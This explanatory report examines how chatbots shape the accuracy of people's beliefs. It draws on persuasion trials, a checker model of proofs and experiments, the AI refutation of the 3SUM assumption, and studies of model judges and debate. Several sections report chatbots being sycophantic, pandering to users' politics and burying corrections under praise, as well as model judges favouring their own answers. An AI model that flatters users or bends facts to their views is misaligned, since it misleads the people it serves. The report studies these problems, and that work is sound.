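The accuracy of a chatbot's claims is only indirect evidence of what its users come to believe. DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) used the consensus among academic economists as its standard of correctness. Each of the 2,144 Americans in the trial held at least one belief that conflicts with that consensus, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that a government's budget works like a household's. ChatGPT had three rounds of conversation to try to change their minds and was instructed to remain truthful.

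Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and 34 percent of people abandoned it completely. But everyone in the trial had a conversation, so we can't tell how much agreement would have fallen without one. Some of the drop might have happened anyway, because the researchers selected people who agreed with a misconception, and people who give a firm answer once often give a milder one the next time.

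The trial gives better evidence on what happens when people think the chatbot is politically biased. Before the conversation, a randomly chosen group read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Their agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points, 28 percent less than without the warning, and 22 percent abandoned it. They also wrote more in reply and argued more. A politician who attacks a chatbot as partisan can therefore make it less able to correct the politician's supporters. The warning didn't depend on the quality of the chatbot's arguments, so it would presumably also protect people from a chatbot that was wrong.

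The other trial, reported in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025), placed a chatbot among human sources. Its 1,265 participants rated true and false political statements on subjects such as immigration and inflation, then saw three responses and could change their ratings. In the control group, all three responses came from other participants. In the other group, a bot wrote one of the three, tailoring it to the reader's preferred news sources and style of argument. On a five-point scale, ratings moved towards the truth by 0.35 points with the bot and 0.10 without it.

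The researchers had told the bot which statements were true, so the result shows that a correct source can improve people's beliefs even when it competes with their peers, but not that a chatbot would have been correct on its own. Given how well GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, a bot given the wrong answers might have moved people just as far in the other direction.

Participants also chose whom to follow in later rounds, and 70 percent of those with a bot followed it at least once. Proma and colleagues report that these participants also followed more accurate people, whose average error was 1.55 points, compared with 2.02 in the control group. If this is right, a chatbot could improve people's beliefs by leading them to better human sources.

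But the researchers calculated these averages in a way that exaggerates the difference. To make the groups comparable, they left out the most accurate source each person followed. In the control group, this removed the best of three people, but in the bot group it often removed the bot instead, because the bot was the most accurate source for anyone who followed it. If errors were spread evenly from 0 to 4 and people chose at random, the average for three people would be 2.0, and leaving out the most accurate one would raise it to 2.6. That increase is larger than the difference in the study, so the evidence that the bot changed people's choice of human sources is weak.

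### Sycophancy and the value of agreement

In all these experiments, the researchers decided in advance what the chatbot would argue for. Brady and Finkel consider this the main weakness of the hopeful evidence, because the researchers had designed those chatbots to challenge people. In ordinary use, nobody assigns the chatbot a position, and sycophancy can lead it to side with the user.

A simple calculation shows what sycophancy does to the information in a chatbot's answer. Suppose a user holds an opinion on a yes-or-no question. With probability s the chatbot simply agrees. Otherwise it judges the question for itself and is right with probability q. Its agreement should then multiply the user's odds of being right by

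[s + (1 − s)q] / [s + (1 − s)(1 − q)].

The numerator is the chance that the chatbot agrees if the user is right, and the denominator is the chance that it agrees if the user is wrong. With q = 0.9 and no sycophancy, the ratio is 9, so someone who was 60 percent sure should become 93 percent sure. If the chatbot agrees automatically in half of cases and answers on the merits in the rest, the ratio drops to 1.7, and the same person should become only 72 percent sure. If it always agrees, the ratio is 1, and its agreement should not change the person's confidence.

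An objection should still count 9 to 1 against the user's opinion however often the chatbot flatters, because a chatbot doesn't object when it is flattering. But flattery makes objections less common. At s = 0.5, the chatbot objects to 45 percent of the user's mistakes instead of 90 percent.

Users who don't realise that a chatbot is sycophantic can become almost certain of a false belief by talking to it. Suppose a chatbot always agrees, and a user is 60 percent sure of a false belief. If the user treats each agreement as an independent judgment that is right 90 percent of the time, three conversations bring them to 99.9 percent. This is double counting within a single person's chats, since the only opinion involved is the user's own. A delusion could grow this way over many conversations. Language Log's post on chatbots and polarisation mentions a 2025 Psychology Today article on such cases,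 *The Emerging Problem of "AI Psychosis"*.

Most people may be less susceptible than this calculation suggests. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which a model was instructed to either strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. Attempts to weaken them reduced people's confidence for up to 21 days, but attempts to strengthen them had no detectable effect. This is some evidence that chatbots don't generally make people more certain of their views. However, a survey experiment would probably miss harm to a small number of people who return to the same subject for months.

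### How chatbots treat a user's opinions

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT and Grok adapt to a user's politics. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played users with five political outlooks, from the populist right to the progressive left, in conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. None of these users stated their ideology. In 60 to 90 percent of conversations, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view. Depending on the user, they also recommended different news sources and stated the same facts with more or less confidence. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views.

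The simulated users were more determined than most real ones. Bisbee and colleagues instructed them to debate the chatbot, try to change its position, and end the conversation once they had convinced it or given up. The audit therefore shows how chatbots respond to sustained pressure, and they may respond differently to a casual question about vaccines. Moving towards the user's view can also make a chatbot more accurate, as it would if the chatbot came to agree with the simulated centrist that vaccines are broadly safe. The clearest evidence of a problem is that the chatbots' confidence in the same facts varied with the user, because the evidence for a fact doesn't depend on who asks about it.

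Chatbots often object to mistakes, but users can miss the objection. People with a false belief rarely ask a chatbot to refute it, and more often ask for something that assumes it is true. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on such requests, which contained a false statement. In some, a student wanted search terms for an exam topic, and in others a professor wanted academic papers. The models pushed back in 65 percent of their responses across five languages. But 29 percent of all responses mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, and these usually put the praise or confirmation first.

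The models also deferred to authority. They pushed back less when the user attributed the false statement to a textbook than to a friend, and their objections to professors tended to be less direct than those to students. This is bad for the belief loop because experts write much of the text that later models learn a subject from.

*Pushback in a Haystack* also tested the responses on 300 English, German and Chinese speakers, who rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a response. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit statement that the claim was wrong reliably lowered the ratings. Even then, only 47 percent of the English speakers' final ratings and 44 percent of the German speakers' were on the inaccurate side of the scale. After indirect pushback, the figure was 29 percent in both languages. Responses averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three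 contained the pushback. Among Chinese speakers, the only version that significantly changed beliefs was affirmation followed by indirect pushback.

The participants were paid crowdworkers who read one reply at a time, so they could not ask what the model meant. Real users could ask, if they noticed that something was wrong. In the same study, starting the model's reply with "Wait a minute" made models push back more often, but it sometimes made them object to true statements too.

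### The Financial Times analysis and its critics

An analysis by the journalist John Burn-Murdoch supports Williams's argument that chatbots return influence to experts. *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, published in the Financial Times in March 2026, used tens of thousands of survey responses about policy and society to test how leading chatbots steer conversations. On average, Grok nudged users towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left. All four moved hardliners on both sides away from the extremes, although chatbots that adapt to their users might be expected to drive opinions apart. The chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiracy claims, such as a link between vaccines and autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

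In a critique for UnHerd (2026), the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch points out that the users in Burn-Murdoch's analysis were language models playing people. Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's new opinion as 80 percent of their old position and 20 percent of the chatbot's. To justify the 20 percent, he cited persuasion research by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, but the chatbots in that research were instructed to persuade people, and the paper doesn't support a general shift of 20 percent.

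This objection is a strong one, because the fixed weight guarantees part of the result. Let x be the user's position and c the answer the chatbot would give to a neutral user. Suppose that it moves a fraction k of the way from c towards the user's position, so that k measures its sycophancy. If the user gives its answer a weight w, then

new distance from c = [1 − w(1 − k)] × old distance from c.

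With w = 0.2 and no sycophancy (k = 0), each conversation shrinks the distance to 80 percent of its previous size. With k = 0.5 it shrinks to 90 percent, and with k = 1 it doesn't change. Opinions move further apart only if k is above 1, meaning the chatbot's answers are more extreme than the user's own views. The simulation assumes that people move and measures only the direction of the chatbots' answers, so its finding is about k.

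The formula also explains how Bisbee and colleagues and Burn-Murdoch could both be right. A chatbot may give a conservative a more conservative answer than it gives a liberal, and still be more moderate than either of them. Rosen-Birch accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, but Burn-Murdoch reports that hardliners moved away from the extremes even when the chatbots had been given their leanings. That would mean k was below 1 in those conversations. It might be higher for real users over months of chatting, because the chatbot has more time to adapt to what they like to hear.

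Even a real shift toward moderate views wouldn't necessarily correct errors. On vaccine safety, the expert view is much closer to the truth than the average of two opposing camps. Many policy questions have no agreed answer against which to judge a shift. The analysis of conspiracy claims is therefore more relevant to accuracy than the analysis of left and right.

Commercial pressure could also increase k. Brady and Finkel compare chatbots with social media platforms, which increased polarisation as a by-product of competing for attention. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and annualised advertising revenue exceeded $100 million within six weeks of their launch. OpenAI has said that advertisements don't influence the answers. Brady and Finkel worry more about advertising's gradual effect on how chatbots are designed, because a company that earns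 money from users' time has a reason to keep them comfortable. Companies also have an incentive to be accurate for business customers, and nobody has measured which incentive is stronger.

### The small effect of ordinary conversations

The calculation also depends on w, the weight people give to a chatbot in ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) comes closest to measuring it. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

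Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points. If Burn-Murdoch's weight of 0.2 suits an open attempt at persuasion, the weight for ordinary use might be nearer 0.02. The distance between a user's view and the chatbot's would then shrink by 2 percent instead of 20.

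Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. Experiments suggesting that chatbots can correct false beliefs may be overstated for the same reason, since a chatbot has few chances to correct people if they seldom raise the subjects they are wrong about. The trial covered one policy and measured attitudes, so it can't show whether people became better informed. Nor does it rule out larger effects on people who ask about a subject every day, or who ask because they want to know the answer.

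Others have reached similar conclusions about persuasion outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as it is in studies, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs 48 to 75 dollars per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with 100 dollars for traditional campaigning. That saving is smaller than one might expect from a machine that can talk to millions of people at once.

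Effects also fade with time. In the study of 19 models, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. A correction that fades this quickly would need to be repeated, and the false belief might return whenever the person went back to the source it came from.

### A trial of ordinary use

Research still lacks a long trial that lets people use chatbots as they normally would and scores the accuracy of their beliefs. Researchers could give volunteers free access to a chatbot for a year, randomly assigning some to the standard version and others to a version that states any correction plainly in its first sentence. Every few months, participants would estimate the probability that certain factual claims are true, including some related to subjects they had discussed. A third group without the free chatbot would show how beliefs change anyway, though many of its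 members would probably use another chatbot.

The trial would need about 13,600 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.034 standard deviations that Velez and colleagues found. About 6,800 per group would be enough if participants' initial answers accounted for half of the variation in their later answers. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily run a trial of this size, but an academic team would struggle to pay for it.

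The choice of questions would matter as much as the number of people. Some should be about facts that the chatbots get wrong, because if the chatbots answered every question correctly, every time they changed someone's mind would count as a correction. Others should be about events that have not yet happened, so that neither the participants nor the chatbots could look up the answer.

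## Whether proofs and experiments keep beliefs accurate

Once an event has happened, it settles every forecast about it, even if most people and all the models were wrong. Proofs and experiments can settle other questions in a similar way. This report calls any procedure that accepts or rejects a claim a checker, which includes proofs, experiments, software tests and human review. If people and developers pass on only what a checker accepts, a claim spreads through the belief loop because it passed a check, however few people believed it beforehand.

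### What a checker does to a stream of claims

Suppose that a share p of the claims reaching a checker are true, and that the checker accepts true claims at a rate a and false ones at a rate f. The share of accepted claims that are true is then

accuracy after checking = pa / [pa + (1 − p)f].

Suppose 300 of 1,000 claims are true, and a checker accepts 90 percent of true claims and 5 percent of false ones. It accepts 270 true claims and 35 false ones, so 89 percent of the claims it accepts are true. A checker that shares the claimants' misconceptions might accept 60 percent of false claims. It would then accept 420 false claims along with the same 270 true ones, so 39 percent of the claims it accepts would be true, not much more than the 30 percent that were true before checking.

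A checker's acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by a/f, which is 18 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. The number of people who believe the claim doesn't appear in the formula. Running the same checker again adds little because it tends to accept the same false claims, so treating the second pass as new evidence would be double counting. In the first case, a second checker with the same rates but unrelated mistakes would raise the probability that the claim is true from 89 to 99 percent.

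Models can also lower p, because they produce claims much faster than people do. If only 1 percent of incoming claims are true, the better of the two checkers is only 15 percent accurate. A reviewer who judges careful colleagues' work well may therefore fail when faced with a large volume of machine-written claims. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules, has a far lower f. If it accepted one false claim in 100,000, it would still be 99.9 percent accurate. This makes mathematics the clearest case of a verifiable domain, a subject with a reliable checker whose mistakes are independent of the claimant's.

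### An assumption that a whole field shared

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. A related problem, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the textbook methods take about n³ steps for n points. Decades of work had sped up these methods by less than any fixed power of n, and researchers came to assume that no method could lower the exponents 2 and 3, even slightly. In *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues call the 3SUM assumption "central in fine-grained complexity", the field that studies such exponents.

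In about 2024, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch wrote down his reasons for believing these assumptions. He published them in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), after the assumptions had turned out to be false. His reasons were his own opinion and the fact that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods, which he noted was not mathematical evidence. For the more famous conjecture that P and NP differ, he could point to a theorem that a fast method for one problem would give fast methods for a vast class of others. He wished for a comparable theorem about 3SUM but doubted that one was possible.

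There were also technical reasons, which *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) sets out. Researchers had found ways, called reductions, to turn both 3SUM and shortest paths into a problem about finding triangles in sparse networks. On the networks these reductions produced, even a perfect method for multiplying matrices seemed to give no gain over brute force. Many specialists came to regard the triangle problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field.

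This evidence was less independent than it looked. Researchers had failed to find better algorithms for dozens of problems, but their failures were correlated because reductions linked the problems and the researchers used much the same tools. A few people did disagree in print. The blog post *our three body problem* (2014) called 3SUM very hard but said a better algorithm could well exist.

### How Claude refuted it

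An Anthropic employee used an internal research version of Claude to investigate open problems in cryptography. One task was to verify and improve some constructions whose security depended on a problem related to 3SUM being hard. Claude instead developed a faster algorithm for that problem, first for typical inputs and then for all inputs. According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, the session produced 16 million tokens (words or parts of words) without human input.

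The core of the algorithm is a faster way to compute part of a matrix product. One matrix has N rows and D columns and the other has D rows and N columns, where D is much smaller than N. Their product has N² entries, but the reductions need only about N²/√D of them. Computing those entries one by one takes about N²√D steps, and the best way of computing the whole product takes about N². Claude's algorithm uses Don Coppersmith's 1982 method, which breaks the product into a tree of smaller multiplications, but it skips every branch that no needed entry uses. The needed entries share most of the remaining branches, so the total falls to about N²/D^0.063 steps.

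Combining this with the reductions gives a method for 3SUM that takes about n^1.9992 steps and one for shortest paths that takes about n^2.9995. Even if the new 3SUM method had the same overhead as the old one, it would halve the work only for lists of at least about 10^376 numbers, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe its overhead as enormous. No timing experiment could have revealed the improvement, so only a proof could show that the assumption was false.

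In September 2026, Anthropic shared the algorithm with Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT, who had earlier tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. They simplified and strengthened Claude's algorithm, replaced its reduction with ones already in the literature, and worked out further consequences. They also developed a version that answers questions about single entries as the questions arrive. After they finished the paper, an Anthropic model wrote formal proofs of the paper's main results in the proof assistant Lean, including every earlier result they depend on.

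Most of what Claude could have read about 3SUM treated the problem as hard, so a model that repeated the most common view would have called it hard too. That view probably still dominates the archive, which holds decades of papers stating the assumption and only a few weeks of papers refuting it. The ingredients of the refutation were also in print, in Coppersmith's method and the reductions, but nobody had combined them. Abreu and colleagues call this kind of combination generalisation, the route on which their small models did worst. The refutation shows that a model can overturn a shared mistake in its training text when a proof can decide the matter, but a single success can't show how often this happens.

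### Six weeks of revision

Other researchers rebuilt the result within weeks of the paper's appearance on 5 October 2026. Nine days after it appeared, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, gave a shorter argument that they had developed with a swarm of AI agents, though it yields a smaller speedup. The same month, Majdoddin (2026), in *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172 and lossless reductions*, used publicly available Claude models to lower the exponents to 1.9945 for 3SUM and 2.9945 for APSP, which makes the saving for 3SUM about seven times as large.

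By 17 November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues had a different 3SUM algorithm that fits on about five pages (*3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, 2026). Their approach also applies to k-SUM, the problem of deciding whether some k numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. In the original paper, Alman and Vassilevska Williams could not improve on the standard running time for four or more numbers. The new approach improves on it for every odd k, so for five numbers it takes fewer than the n³ steps that researchers had thought necessary. Chan and colleagues suggest that understanding and clear exposition may now matter more than small improvements. In this case at least, an AI's discovery led people to do more work of their own, contrary to what the knowledge-collapse model would predict.

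Researchers had used the assumption to argue that many other problems were hard, so correcting it meant correcting those arguments too. *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness* (2026) describes the chains of reductions as intact but without a valid source of hardness. The affected results were easy to identify because each theorem had named the assumption it relied on. Most beliefs in a belief loop come with no record of what they depend on, so someone who stops believing a claim about a drug can't look up which of their other opinions came from it.

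Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, rescued 19 of the lost results, partly so that colleagues could keep teaching them that semester. One concerns whether a rod-shaped robot can move past a set of obstacles. Fischer replaces the 3SUM assumption with the assumption that no method for finding four or more evenly spaced numbers in a set is much faster than the known ones. This assumption again rests partly on nobody having found such a method, and that kind of evidence proved misleading for 3SUM. Fischer also gives a structural reason why the new technique doesn't seem to apply, and argues that such an assumption usefully marks the limits of current techniques even if it later proves false.

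A belief can also be wrong even when there are structural reasons for confidence in it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had explained why satisfiability problems, which ask whether a logical formula can be true, differ from 3SUM and might require other techniques. On 27 October, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard satisfiability problems are. An internal Claude model produced the proof, which also has a Lean version. The proof's web page is labelled "Human understanding: some parts". People can therefore be certain that a result is true before anyone fully understands why.

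### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to judge whether the statement expresses what they meant. If the statement's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, so Lean will accept a proof of a worthless theorem. Definitions can also mislead. Lean's standard library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a theorem about ratios may cover cases its author never considered.

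The maintainers of a public Lean benchmark therefore review each new problem carefully before adding it, then let software alone decide whether a submitted proof solves it. The software check has an f close to zero, but a mistake in the review affects every proof that follows.

A formal proof may also cover only part of a claim. Majdoddin's Lean proofs leave out the running times, although speed is the point of the paper, so readers must rely on the ordinary written argument for those. The version of a claim that spreads between AI and people is usually less precise than the original. If a chatbot told people that AI had found a faster way to plan routes, it would be relying on a correct theorem about shortest paths, but the algorithm saves no time in practice.

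### Training on checkable rewards

Developers can use checkers during training as well as afterwards. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program marks each of them, and training makes the answers that passed more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described a method in which each answer's training signal is

(its reward − the average reward of the group) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

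Suppose, as in the earlier example of a shared error, the model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 45 percent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for any other, each right answer gets a signal of about +1.2 and each wrong one about −0.8, so training favours the right answer even though that wrong answer is more common. DeepSeek applied the method to a model without first training it on worked solutions, and its score on competition mathematics problems rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent.

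The method needs at least one right answer in each group, because if all the answers are wrong, they get the same reward and the training signal is zero. The reward must also come from outside the model. A developer without an answer key could reward whichever answer the model gives most often, but when that answer is wrong, this would reinforce the error.

Faulty tests limit how accurate a model can become, even with more training. In the first example above, 11 percent of the claims that pass are false. If training raised the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, until nearly everything the model wrote passed, 11 percent of its answers would still be wrong. The share of wrong answers could be higher if wrong answers that pass are easier to find than right ones.

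Software tests can accept many faulty programs. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) expanded the tests for a popular set of programming problems about 80-fold. The new tests caught faulty programs that the original tests had accepted, and the largest drops in models' measured success rates ranged from 19 to 29 percent. If developers had used the original tests as rewards, they would have trained models to write some of those faulty programs.

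### What Go players learned

The board game Go offers the best record of experts learning from a machine that had passed a test of skill. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Later programs learned by playing against themselves, using the result of each game as the reward, so traditional opinions about good moves didn't shape their play.

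Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves played by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each one, a superhuman program estimated the chance of winning after the player's move and after the move it would have chosen. If those chances were 51 and 55 percent, for example, the player's move was 4 percentage points worse. Decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived. Professionals also played more previously unrecorded moves, and these new moves became more closely associated with good decisions. Learning from AI therefore made their play more accurate without making it more uniform, at least by this measure.

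*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a second study, analyzed about 750,000 moves by 1,242 professional Go players. After the AI programs appeared, players made fewer errors, and their worst mistake in each game became less serious. The gains were largest among younger players and early in the game, when the outcome is most uncertain. Both studies compare play before and after the programs appeared, so other changes in training may have contributed. Go players had a check that chatbot users often lack, because a move that only looked good would lose them games.

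Measuring players with a Go program could also hide mistakes that they picked up from such programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to exploit the leading program, KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of games by luring KataGo into serious blunders, and people could learn the same trick. KataGo had trained by playing against itself, so it never faced an opponent that targeted this weakness. The positions are unusual and probably affect few of the professional moves in these studies. Still, a player who checked their ideas only with KataGo would have missed the same mistakes.

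### When a test takes weeks

Laboratory experiments bring in fresh evidence, but they are slower than proofs or games, and someone has to interpret the result. A robotic laboratory in California shows both difficulties. In *An Autonomous Laboratory for the Accelerated Synthesis of Novel Materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) used it to try to make 58 compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. AI models suggested recipes based on published research, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from X-ray measurements. The researchers reported that the laboratory made 41 of the compounds in 17 days.

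In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined an autonomous laboratory's measurements and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds in which different elements occupy the same set of positions at random. The calculations had assumed that every atom has a fixed place, and the automated analysis had not properly considered the alternative. So although the X-ray data were real evidence, the analysis used to check the predictions shared one of their assumptions. Specialists found the mistake because the measurements were available to examine.

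Testing is also slow. At a rate of 58 compounds in 17 days, it would take about 300 years to test the roughly 380,000 stable materials that Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted in 2023. Laboratories have to choose which predictions to test, and the untested ones may circulate as if someone had tested them.

Checking published experiments is slow too. *Investigating the Replicability of Preclinical Cancer Biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. The project repeated only 50 experiments from 23 papers, partly because necessary details and materials from the original experiments were missing. The effects it found were typically 85 percent smaller than the published ones.

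A claim that nobody tests passes whether it is true or false, so a and f are both 1. Suppose a laboratory tests only half of its claims, using the better checker from the first example, and circulates the untested half alongside the claims that pass. Then 44 percent of the circulating claims are true, compared with 89 percent if the laboratory had tested them all. If it tests only a tenth, 32 percent are true, barely more than the 30 percent that were true at the start. A model trained on the resulting papers can do better only if it learns which claims were tested.

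## Beliefs that no test can settle

A laboratory with enough time could test every compound on its list, but many of the questions people ask chatbots have no such test. People's answers to those questions still end up in the next model's training data.

### From a proof to a moral judgment

Claims differ by degrees in how far anything outside opinion can settle them.

| Claim | What would count as an error | What could reveal it |
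|---|---|---|
| This proof shows that there are infinitely many primes | A step that doesn't follow | A proof assistant |
| There is an 80 percent chance that inflation will fall next year | A probability out of line with how often such forecasts come true | The forecaster's record on many questions |
| Without the printing press, the Reformation would have failed | A wrong account of what would have happened otherwise | New documents, or a comparison of towns with and without presses, but never a rerun |
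| World population will be below nine billion in 2100 | A higher count | The count in 2100, and until then only nearer signs such as birth rates |
| It is wrong to raise animals for food | Philosophers disagree: a mismatch with a moral fact, a conflict with one's other principles, or nothing at all | A contradiction, or a mistake about a relevant fact, such as what animals feel |

A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, since an event with an 80 percent chance fails to happen a fifth of the time. It takes roughly 80 forecasts to distinguish a forecaster whose "80 percent" events happen 80 percent of the time from one whose events happen 70 percent of the time. The forecast for 2100 has an answer as definite as next year's, but nobody can build up a record on such questions in time to be useful. If developers retrain once a year, the belief will go through the feedback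 loop more than 70 times before the outcome is known.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a conceptual question as one that has no accessible ground truth and no agreed method for resolving it, but on which people can still make progress by arguing. Many subjects include both conceptual questions and questions that can be settled. For example, a proof can show whether a list of requirements for a voting system contradicts itself, but not whether a fair system should meet those requirements.

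### Experts and rating guides

Cooper and colleagues think experts can judge arguments more reliably than conclusions. They collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics, and rated each from 0 to 1 for strength, correctness and other qualities.

One of the texts contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. It runs as follows: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because what Aunt Dahlia believes is a fact about her. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, which implies that her moral beliefs are true. Claude Opus 4 gave the critique 0.9, an error that can be recognized without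 settling any question in ethics.

In a test on 52 critiques, four to six people gave independent ratings and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. They were told not to change a rating just because others disagreed. On average, each rater's first scores were 0.08 to 0.13 away from the group's final average, and their last scores were 0.06 to 0.07 away. They came to agree on the strength of one critique even though they disagreed about its conclusion. Three large disagreements remained, including one about how compelling a thought experiment was.

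A panel shares the claimant's mistakes when both learned the subject from the same people or have the same intuitions. This is a real risk here because Emery Cooper alone supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings. LMCA, a newer collection of the same kind, has 1,461 arguments and 2,140 ratings. Anthropic, which uses LMCA in an index of conceptual reasoning, says Cooper rated nearly all of the arguments. Epoch AI reports each model's score as the correlation between its ratings and the experts', so a model could score well partly by learning what one careful person finds convincing.

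Rating guides, which list what a judge should look for, make judges' ratings more consistent, but every judge then misses whatever the guide leaves out. A guide shares the claimant's mistakes if its author and the claimant have the same idea of a good answer, which is most likely when a model wrote both the guide and the claim. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that model judges, and even model-written guides, undervalued expert human writing relative to fluent model prose, so training on such scores would teach a model to write worse.

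### Models judging models

Developers increasingly use models as judges because human experts are slow and expensive. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising American physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one.

A model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared the rank each answer got from its own model with the average rank the other seven models gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's bias was nearly three places. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer in 99.4 percent of comparisons, but the whole panel also ranked its answers best by a wide margin, so its bias was just under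 one place. The weakest model, Qwen 3.8 27B, preferred its own answer in only 19 percent of comparisons but still ranked it higher than the others did.

The bias was about the same (1.26 places) when the judges had no rating guide. Revealing the names of the models reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions. The judges therefore seem to respond to something in the answers, such as style or a way of reasoning. Models that rank the same answer differently can't all be right, so their disagreement reveals errors even when the correct ranking is unknown. The study can't show which judges are wrong, because the physicians' review was incomplete.

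Models also favour answers from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four older families of open models and showed no judge its own answers. A candidate got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from the other judges. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word by word, and allowing for this reduced the family effect by 61 percent. If familiarity is part of the cause, a model may also favour claims that resemble what earlier models wrote, whether or not they are true. This is a guess, because the study measured only how predictable the first 400 characters of each answer were, not how familiar particular claims were.

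The choice of judges can affect the result. In 18.5 percent of comparisons, other combinations of judges produced a different winner or a different tie than a balanced panel did.

### Debate

Each side in a debate has a reason to look for flaws in the other's case. But if both sides are copies of one model, neither is likely to raise an objection that the model hasn't learned or gives little weight. A judge from the same model family probably wouldn't notice that the objection was missing either.

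He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, found a way to study this without knowing the right answers. A rational person can't predict which way the next piece of evidence will move them, because if they could, they would already have moved. He and colleagues therefore fit the equation

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + noise

to many questions at once. Rational updating gives an M of zero. A positive M means entrenchment, in which beliefs tend to move further towards the side they started on. A negative M means over-reaction, as *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) explains in reusing the test. With an M of 0.1, two beliefs that start at 30 and 80 percent end up 55 points apart instead of 50.

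He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and used another model to identify the belief expressed at each step of their reasoning. When a model reasoned alone, M averaged 0.037 on forecasts, 0.086 on whether a conference would accept a paper, and 0.103 on contested questions from Change My View. Entrenchment was therefore worst on the contested questions, where no outcome could correct it. When a model debated a copy of itself, the published scores averaged about −0.01 on forecasts, 0.14 on papers and 0.07 on contested questions. Debate seems to have eliminated entrenchment on forecasts and made it worse on papers, though the debate scores are noisy.

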